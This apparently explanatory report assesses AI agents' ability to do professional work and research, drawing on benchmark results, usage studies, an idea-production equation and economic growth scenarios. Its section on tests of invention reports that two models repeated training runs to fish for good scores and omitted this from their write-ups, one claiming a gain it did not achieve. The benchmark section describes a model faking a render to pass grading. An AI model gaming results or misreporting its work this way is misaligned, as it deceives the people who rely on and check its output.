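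Code does most of the grading by comparing the program's files with the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the result must meet before anything else counts. For instance, a program that writes instructions for a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece, however good the rest of its work is. A program passes a task only with full marks.

In June 2026 the best system was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It passed 24% of the tasks overall, with 38% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Code's failures when running Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Programs that lacked information about how a profession does something tended to write a quick script instead of opening the specialist software.

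Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on nearly the same tasks, the top result on *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the exam. A new set of 122 tasks has since replaced the old one. On the new leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. The new tasks may be slightly easier, since Opus 5.5 scored five points higher on them, so the rise from 24% to 38.2% is the fairer measure of progress.

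### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2's results show how much the choice of test matters. It won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval at a high reasoning setting, but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings is far too small to explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
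| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Files from specialist software |
| What counts as success | An expert finds it as good or better | A client would accept it, and it's as good as the freelancer's | Full marks on every check |
| Who grades | Experts in the occupation | Trained human evaluators | Mostly code |
| Best score | About 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

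Task length doesn't explain very well why programs can do some work and not other work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests programs on work by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers that takes an expert only about two hours. The best score was 24% in January 2026 and, according to Brand and Burnham, 30% in February. By then, GPT-5.2 Pro was already beating experts on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that programs did no worse on long projects than on short ones in the Remote Labor Index. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon, which uses human time to measure difficulty, doesn't fit this mixture of work.

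The APEX-Agents tasks are probably hard because their files are disorganized. The folders contain duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients, and the program has to find what matters. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, supply only what the task needs. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, so the low score is partly deliberate.

File types seem to explain much of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Language models learned from text, which is closer to a report or spreadsheet than to an animation. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes early results that looked childlike, videos that stopped partway through, and a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Programs did better on sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports. They also had to work on Linux, where Photoshop and some popular design tools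 don't run, so a professional with the usual software had an advantage.

Measured performance also depends heavily on the pass mark. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks on the new version of Agents' Last Exam but full marks on only 45.9% of the tasks. The lower figure matters more if the result will go straight to a client rather than serve as a first draft, for which the higher figure is more relevant. Requiring full marks can be too strict, because a second expert might reasonably do the job in a way that the grading code doesn't accept.

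Replacing human graders with an AI model can inflate the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched people's decisions on older programs. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a completion rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to design a bathroom and render a realistic picture from its 3D model. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still poor at operating 3D software.

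The ranking of programs changes between tests. Opus 5.5 rates slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, though the gap is within the margin of error. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5.

### The weakest occupations

The occupations that programs handle worst are the most likely bottlenecks. Sun and colleagues used partial marks to compare how GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 performed across fields. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, where they earned roughly 55–85% of the marks. They earned about 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. The two models come from different companies but had very similar strengths and weaknesses, which suggests the pattern comes from how developers generally train models. For example, programming offers far more practice material than most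 professions do.

Tests of particular kinds of work point to other weaknesses. The table gives the best scores Snorkel AI lists for several of these tests.

| Work | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Building financial models in spreadsheets | MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% |
| Managing sales and revenue systems | SnorkelRevOps | 18.4% |
| Financial analysis and compliance | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | 25.1% |
| Manufacturing decisions | SnorkelManufacturing | 27.8% |
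| Insurance underwriting | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | 30.5% |
| Legal procedure | SnorkelLegal | 46.0% |
| Complex work at the command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% |
| Scientific workflows | Terminal-Bench-Science | 68.1% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because designers choose how hard to make their tests, and a test that every model passes soon disappears from the leaderboards. Still, the manufacturing and underwriting tests both require decisions based on incomplete evidence from several sources. A factory manager, for example, may have to combine a supplier's email, a drawing and last night's readings from a machine. Such decisions are common in real jobs, but GDPval mostly leaves them out.

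Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work helps show which weaknesses would matter most. Manufacturing decisions are closely tied to food, energy and shelter, which an economy needs more of as it grows. Education is harder to place, because people could go on teaching for decades while output rose, but somebody would also have to train workers for the jobs that programs couldn't do.

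Some weaknesses may go unnoticed because hardly anyone tests for them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that tests of AI agents neglect management and law, although both are highly digital and account for a lot of money. The tests also neglect the skill of interacting with others. The new version of Agents' Last Exam covers every field but has only two tasks in law, so one lucky pass would raise the law score by 50 points. It has two tasks in education and one in the social sciences, compared with 19 each in computing, business and health.

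If the 41.3% from the Remote Labor Index applied to all work that people can do from home, which earns about 46% of American wages, current programs would cover 19% of work by pay. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the task model's labour-only ceilings on total output would be 1.2 times the current level if nobody changes tasks and 1.5 times if everyone can. Even the higher ceiling equals only about 18 months of growth at 32% a year. This rough estimate is also generous, because it leaves out the cost of checking.

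### What people actually hand over

Records of use show which of these abilities people rely on. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), which tracks how people use Claude, reports that computing and mathematical work makes up about 30% of use. Those occupations employ 4% of American workers. Managers are 23% of the users who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, so managers use Claude mostly for other work. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

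Personal conversations make up about 35% of chats with Claude on weekdays and just under half at weekends. When people use it for work, the most common results are documents and reports (20% of conversations), explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%).

Anthropic also separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and the program work on it together. In November 2025, 45% of conversations on its chat service were automation and 52% were augmentation. By February 2026, augmentation was at 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. These are shares of conversations, not working time, so a request to translate one sentence counts as much as a request for a market study.

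People delegate much more when they use agents. A typical chat conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single instruction. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than its other products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. A gap remained when the products ran the same model, so part of the increase has little to do with the model's ability.

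OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a similar move from short conversations to long tasks that people hand over whole. By May 2026, 70% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour, and a quarter had made one for more than eight hours' work, NeuronFeed reports. These figures include people who made only one such request, and they don't measure how often the results were good. Inside OpenAI, even the legal, finance and recruiting departments now use Codex more than ordinary chat. Staff at an AI company aren't typical workers, but the range of departments suggests that a coding agent can be useful to people who don't program.

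Results from real use partly conflict with those from the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic found in January that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The results may differ because most of Claude's work is text and code, where longer tasks tend to be harder, while freelance projects vary too much in kind for length to matter. Even after Anthropic adjusted for Claude's failures and each task's importance, Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design.

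People also use one program for the work of several occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to a different occupation from the user's own. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the figure was 43.5%. The two percentages imply that only about 39% of work messages were about occupation-specific tasks. The rest concerned things that nearly everyone does, such as writing emails. These figures don't show how much specialist work the program replaced, because a shop owner who asks ChatGPT to review a contract might otherwise have paid a lawyer or might have signed it without reading it.

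People use the program for a much narrower range of tasks than it can do. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Anthropic's chat service in November 2025, and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Both shares had risen since the previous report. A firm has to build that connection, so it makes sense to start with one task that comes up thousands of times a day. People also stay more involved when the work is higher-paid. Users wrote about 1.5 times as many messages in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in those about tasks from the worst-paid third.

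### Work that no test covers

All three broad tests end within about a day. The mid-2026 runs of the Remote Labor Index allowed 24 hours, and the June version of Agents' Last Exam allowed five hours. A project manager may be valuable for remembering in October why the team rejected a supplier in March, and for noticing that the reason no longer applies. None of the tests runs long enough to show whether a program could do that, or whether it would spoil six months of good work by forgetting.

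Dealing with people is missing from these tests mostly because it's hard to score. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed contact with the client, along with work such as search-engine optimisation, where the results take months to appear. Some narrower tests cover customer service, such as the simulated bank that Tablan and colleagues used, but those customers' problems have correct solutions. It's unclear what a grader would compare the result with if the task were to calm two colleagues who both think they were promised the same promotion.

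The tests also leave out deciding what to do. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks without a checkable result, such as designing a new game, and accepted ones like exactly rebuilding an existing game, which somebody had already decided was worth making. Brand and Burnham expect that even programs with perfect scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would change professional jobs rather than remove them, with people spending more of their time on planning, delegating and checking.

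Of the things an occupation requires, responsibility is the least like a skill. An engineer who signs off a bridge can lose their licence if it collapses, and the client is partly paying for that accountability. A program could do the calculations better than the engineer and still be unable to take the blame. The company that sells the program could accept responsibility instead by insuring customers against the program's mistakes, but it would probably do so only for work where it knew the failure rate.

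## Whether automating research alone would be enough

Research employs few people, so a program that could only do research would fail any test based on how many jobs it could take over. Karnofsky argued in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) that such a program could still transform the world. He imagined AI that automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

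Karnofsky's argument starts from the premise that new ideas come from people, and the human population grows slowly. A company could copy AI researchers as fast as it could find chips to run them on. Some of their ideas would lead to better or cheaper AI researchers, which would have more ideas, and so on. Karnofsky thought the AI of 2021 didn't set off this loop because people still had to do part of the work. The AI researchers wouldn't have to be smarter than people, as long as they were as good as people at producing more AI researchers.

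PASTA could be one program or many. Karnofsky expected companies to build different systems for jobs such as writing papers and criticising designs, until some set of them could do all the research work that had once needed a person. He illustrated how training might work with a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which human judges score the AI's moves. He considered this wildly impractical and expected AI judges to do much of the scoring, for example by looking for errors in papers.

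The results of research spread further than those of most other work. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to make cement lowers costs on every building site that adopts it, while an accountant who works twice as fast just does twice as many accounts. The ceiling in the task model depends on the assumption that people get no better at the tasks left to them. Research could raise that ceiling by making builders more productive, or remove it by producing robots that can build. Research can also improve the program itself.

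### How long a boost to research lasts

Economists usually describe the growth of ideas with an equation like this:

growth rate of technology = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, or how much an economy can produce with given workers and machines. S is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same researchers make progress only an eighth as fast once technology has doubled.

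The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is about 3 for the American economy, if λ is 1. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology then improves by about 1.3% a year (4% ÷ 3), because the extra effort only just makes up for the harder problems. If AI made research effort ten times larger overnight, and effort then kept growing by 4% a year, technology would at first improve by 13% a year. The rate would fall to about 5% after five years and 3.4% after ten, and by then technology would be 58% ahead of where it would have been. The lead would eventually level off, with technology 2.15 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10^(1/3)).

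Progress stays faster only if research effort keeps growing at a faster rate. If AI did all research and its effort grew 2.5-fold a year indefinitely, matching the recent growth in sales of AI computing power, technology would eventually improve by 36% a year (2.5^(1/3) = 1.36), enough to pass Cotra's growth test. This is about the best case for Karnofsky's argument, but chip production couldn't grow that fast for long unless the rest of the economy also grew quickly, and the equation leaves out every input to research other than researchers.

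### The work in a research project

A team looking for a better battery material has to pick a question worth several years of work, find out what others have tried, and design an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Then it has to order chemicals, make samples, repair the instrument that measures them, and notice when an exciting result came from a contaminated sample. After that, it has to analyze the results, write the paper, answer the reviewers' objections, and convince a manufacturer.

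Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and others, classifies research work using a list of 7,262 tasks. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes 28.6% of research time, analysing it 27.6%, and writing and communication 16%. These figures exclude teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up 63% of researchers' working hours.

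AI research needs less laboratory work, but it's still varied. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's own agents into these categories and reports that every type grew between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

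Research is therefore a small part of employment but needs a wide range of abilities. A program that could do all the desk work in the battery project would have to plan over months, write code, learn one laboratory's habits and argue with reviewers, which would make it close to a virtual worker. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold can make one step far faster, but somebody has to connect that step to the others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that scientists use specialised models for predictions in their own field alongside language models for coding, general analysis and drafting papers.

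Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe much of science as a search through enormous numbers of possible questions and designs. They expect AI to help with the search while human judgment remains essential. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz reports that he let Claude look for uses for a set of exact calculation methods. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but many were correct without being interesting. The work improved after he brought in experts who knew what people in their fields wanted to find out. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that in a much larger experiment, 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research but also needed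 human guidance.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticise it.

### Scenarios for faster science

Hermle and colleagues also modelled how much more research the same budget could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main results, as multiples of present output:

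| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | AI does all non-physical research work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3–4 |

The middle column is close to what simple arithmetic would give. If AI takes over a share of a project's hours and researchers spend the saved time on further projects, output rises to 1/(1 − share) times its original level. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the study's estimate that current AI could take over 27–52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, which would raise output to 1.4 to 2.1 times its original level.

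By the same arithmetic, a fifteenfold rise requires people to do less than 7% of the work they now do on each project. This is conceivable in statistics, where almost none of the work is physical. In laboratory sciences, physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time, so the simple formula gives only a 2.5-fold rise even if everything else is automated. The model's figure of three to four presumably includes some time saved on bench work too.

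Hermle and colleagues present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Their model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, and it doesn't measure whether the additional hypotheses would be good. Fifteen times as many statistics papers might bring much less than fifteen times as much progress, for the reasons λ and β represent.

Scientists have so far reported more modest gains. Those surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, which allows at most 21% more work in a 40-hour week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need for more checking. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helped less in the laboratory. A scientist who has time to test only two of ten promising molecules gains little if AI suggests an eleventh.

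*Bridging Distant Ideas*, drawing on Jones's work, makes the general point that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks, as in the economy as a whole. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) considers upper limits, taken from optimistic scenarios, of about 100-fold acceleration for thinking tasks and 25-fold for physical ones. If a project is 60% thinking and 40% physical work, making only the thinking 100 times faster would speed up the project 2.5-fold. Making the physical work 25 times faster as well would speed it up 45-fold. Nearly all of the second gain depends on laboratory robots, which can't shorten the time a patient takes to respond to a drug.

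### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have a strong motive to automate their own research, and their work is mostly digital. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
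| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A shorter task counts as a success if nobody stepped in. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The averages also combine very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests.

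OpenAI's staff still criticised the agents' judgment about research. They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are only impressions from interviews, but they suggest that people's lead in ideas may be shrinking.

Completed tasks don't necessarily lead to faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress itself at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of interviews and access to internal data, estimates that the company improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration,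 which would mean that AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That is a large effect, but the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica adds that the speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. It's also unclear whether faster progress on well-defined tasks means faster progress on vaguer ones.

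METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speedup over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among its central conclusions. However, a chart described by EconoTimes offers rough evidence of diminishing returns. In it, each billion dollars of AI spending bought 6.58 points on a capability index in 2024 but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. The idea equation predicts that when β is above zero, progress can speed up even as each further step costs more, provided spending grows fast enough.

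### Tests of invention

OpenAI's researchers decide what to do before they delegate a task, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a whole project, starting with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for AI, and had to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

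Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed that it did. Sol's figure rises to 35% under a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but hardly mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own write-up entirely. Anyone using such research would have to check every result, which would take away much of the saving from automation.

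Newer models did better, probably because they remembered the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments, so having the right idea evidently wasn't enough. Still, this is one invention in one field, and people also fail at most of the methods they try to invent.

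*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar gap between engineering and research. The researchers gave agents plenty of resources and the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, then had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the design is useful because the judges had already worked on exactly the same questions.

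Agents seem better suited to improving a metric that someone else has chosen. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps it takes to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The successful changes were mostly to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Every attempt produced a clear score, and the agents never had to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing.

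### Why mathematics may be the easiest case

In mathematics AI has gone much further. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s.

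These results make it hard to argue that AI can't have new ideas. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's October proof of it introduces a completely new construction.

But mathematics has several features that most research lacks. A 9% success rate is excellent if a computer can pick out the correct proofs, and about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for doing so. With the same success rate in drug trials, researchers would wait years to learn of each failure. Mathematicians had already stated the problems and agreed that they mattered, so the model didn't need to judge what was worth studying. Most of what it needed to know was in print, and the work didn't depend on equipment that could break.

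Checking results takes work even in a field with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Finding that error could have taken much longer in a field without formal proofs.

A famous result may also do little for output. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, based on a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The method refuted a standard assumption in computer science by reducing the number of steps for a list of n numbers from about n² to n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, the difference is less than 2%, even ignoring overhead. Theorems sometimes prove valuable decades later, but that is too late for a growth test that covers the next ten or twenty years.

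### Feedback from better software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the fastest version of Karnofsky's loop. It supposes that AI does all AI research but nobody builds more chips. Better software would let the existing chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In the idea equation, r equals λ/β.

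The table sets λ to 1, lets research effort grow in proportion to software efficiency, and starts with a doubling that takes 100 days.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 476 days | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.25 | 29 days | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 4 days | 11 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. That gain is enormous even if r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the doublings keep getting faster until something else limits them. Bloom's β of 3 would make r only about a third for the economy as a whole, so the argument depends on software research being unusually productive. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress in algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But past data can't settle whether r is 0.8 or 1.25, and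 the table shows how much the outcome differs between those values.

The two obvious obstacles are that training a new model takes months and that testing an idea takes a lot of computing. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both. How much limited computing slows research depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose the two count equally in AI research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If thinking becomes ten times more plentiful and the computing for experiments stays the same, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited thinking would only double its speed. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the thinking would make research 3.2 times as fast, and more thinking would keep speeding it up without limit.

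Better researchers could waste fewer experiments, and more efficient software would reduce the computing each experiment needs. Both are good reasons to expect an elasticity well above 0.5 for a while. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so the most important tests may still need a lot of computing. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as AI removes others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm improved a model. It cites a pilot study that asked forecasters to suppose AI could outdo people on month-long research projects. They gave an 18% chance that the progress of 2018–2024 could then fit into two years.

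### Research first or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued against the focus on research in a 2025 article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They wrote that deliberate research and development explains less of past growth than people assume, because much of that growth came from investment in machines and buildings and from firms copying or gradually improving what they do. They also thought that research jobs need such a mixture of abilities that an AI able to do them could do most other jobs too. Firms would then use it across all kinds of paid work, and research accounts for only a few percent of total wages.

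The idea equation gives some support to their first point. Ten times the research effort would put technology 58% ahead after a decade. Making all intellectual work free could raise output by 90% in the task model's labour-only version, or by 240% if workers could move to other tasks. These numbers are idealised, but a one-off boost to research doesn't clearly do more than broad automation, and it takes longer to have an effect. Automating research would do more if research effort kept multiplying every year, as it would in Karnofsky's loop.

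The evidence from 2026 supports their second point less well. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet it still scores badly on spreadsheet modelling and insurance underwriting, so it could do at least one kind of research before it had general office skills. AI companies' own research is also changing faster than most office work. But mathematics and programming are unusually easy for a computer to check, and laboratory science looks much more like the broad mixture Erdil and Barnett had in mind.

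Automation may therefore reach AI research early and most other research late. The first large benefit of automated research would then be a better AI program, which would be valuable mainly for doing ordinary jobs. Karnofsky could be partly right that research would speed things up, and Erdil and Barnett could be partly right that broad automation would supply most of the output. Taking a new battery from the laboratory to full production would still require several years.

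## How fast the economy could respond

A transformative program would take time to raise output, because firms would have to rearrange their work around it and someone would have to build the chips, power stations and machines it needs. These delays could determine whether growth reaches the 32% a year in Cotra's test or rises by a few percentage points over several decades.

### Electricity in American factories

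Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David, who compared electric power with computers in a 1990 article, traced much of the delay to factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor. Replacing it with one large electric motor saved some coal and changed little else. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. That usually meant building a new factory, and owners rarely replaced one that still worked.

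Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the 1910s and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. David credited electrification with roughly half of the acceleration. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, electrification would have added only about half a percentage point to total annual growth. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) makes a similar point about the fifty years after 1870. By the end of them people were living in an entirely different world, yet its author knows of no extreme growth figures from those years.

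A program should spread faster than electric motors did. A firm can start using it the same day, and the program can write much of the software that connects it to the firm's records. Narrow systems would probably spread more slowly, since the firm would have to choose, buy and connect one for each task. Even with a broad program, a bank has to decide who approves a loan the program recommends, and who is responsible if the loan isn't repaid.

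AI use in late 2026 is widespread but shallow. In a survey described in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and about a third had begun to use it at scale. It is unclear how long the gains will continue. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, with the dynamo, whose effect lasted longer.

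### Machines and permits

Economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* point out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build. An economy already at full employment also has to give something up to build them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on factories fell by 22% after adjusting for construction costs. A boom in one kind of building can squeeze out others, for example by raising interest rates. A shortage of factories would matter more if the program's next task were to build robots.

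Regulation causes a different kind of delay. A program could design a power line in an afternoon and draft every application for it, but it couldn't shorten a consultation period that the law fixes at six months. Governments can change such laws, and they would have a strong reason to if a rival had already done so. In about six years, an economy growing at 15% a year would double in size relative to one growing at 2%. That pressure seems likely to remove some barriers within a decade, though not within a year or two.

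### Why cheap output counts for less

Falling prices can slow measured growth even if nothing holds up the automated sectors. Total growth is an average of the growth of different products, weighted by what people spend on them. Suppose half of all spending goes to a sector whose output grows by 50% a year thanks to automation, and the other half goes to a sector that grows by 2%. At first the economy grows by 26% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the automated sector's prices fall faster than its output rises, so people spend less and less of their money on it:

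| Years | Automated sector's output | Its share of spending | Total growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 26% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13% | 8% |
| 10 | 58 | 2% | 3% |

The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath thought explosive growth might "eat itself" in this way. In a review that *On not feeling the AGI* quotes, he wrote that one pair of shoes can easily replace another, but people want both shoes and live concerts.

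In the example above, productivity in the second sector never rises. The result changes if automation reaches that sector too, or if people keep finding new uses for what has become cheap.

### The Korinek and Jones scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combine several of these effects in a model of the United States up to 2030. Anthropic published the paper, which gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI directly affects only their tasks. Everyone else, such as builders and electricians, feels the effects indirectly. The model then works as follows:

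1. AI can help with a share m of the economy's work, measured by pay, and people actually use it for a share d of that. AI therefore has a part in m × d of all work.
2. On that work, productivity rises by a, measured as a logarithm. Workers earn 60% of national income, so productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.6 × m × d × a.
3. AI either assists a worker or does the work alone. Work that it does alone requires capital instead of labour, which raises the return on capital and encourages people to supply more of it.
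4. Displaced workers look for jobs, mostly in the other group. Their old wages fall slowly and switching occupations is hard, so unemployment rises for a while.
5. Research receives a share of GDP, so a richer economy does more of it and slowly accumulates more ideas.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can help with (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it where people use AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
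| All work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, or almost half of the 62% that is cognitive today. Growth of 15% a year would double output in about five years. That would be unprecedented for the United States, but only half as fast as the 32% test requires.

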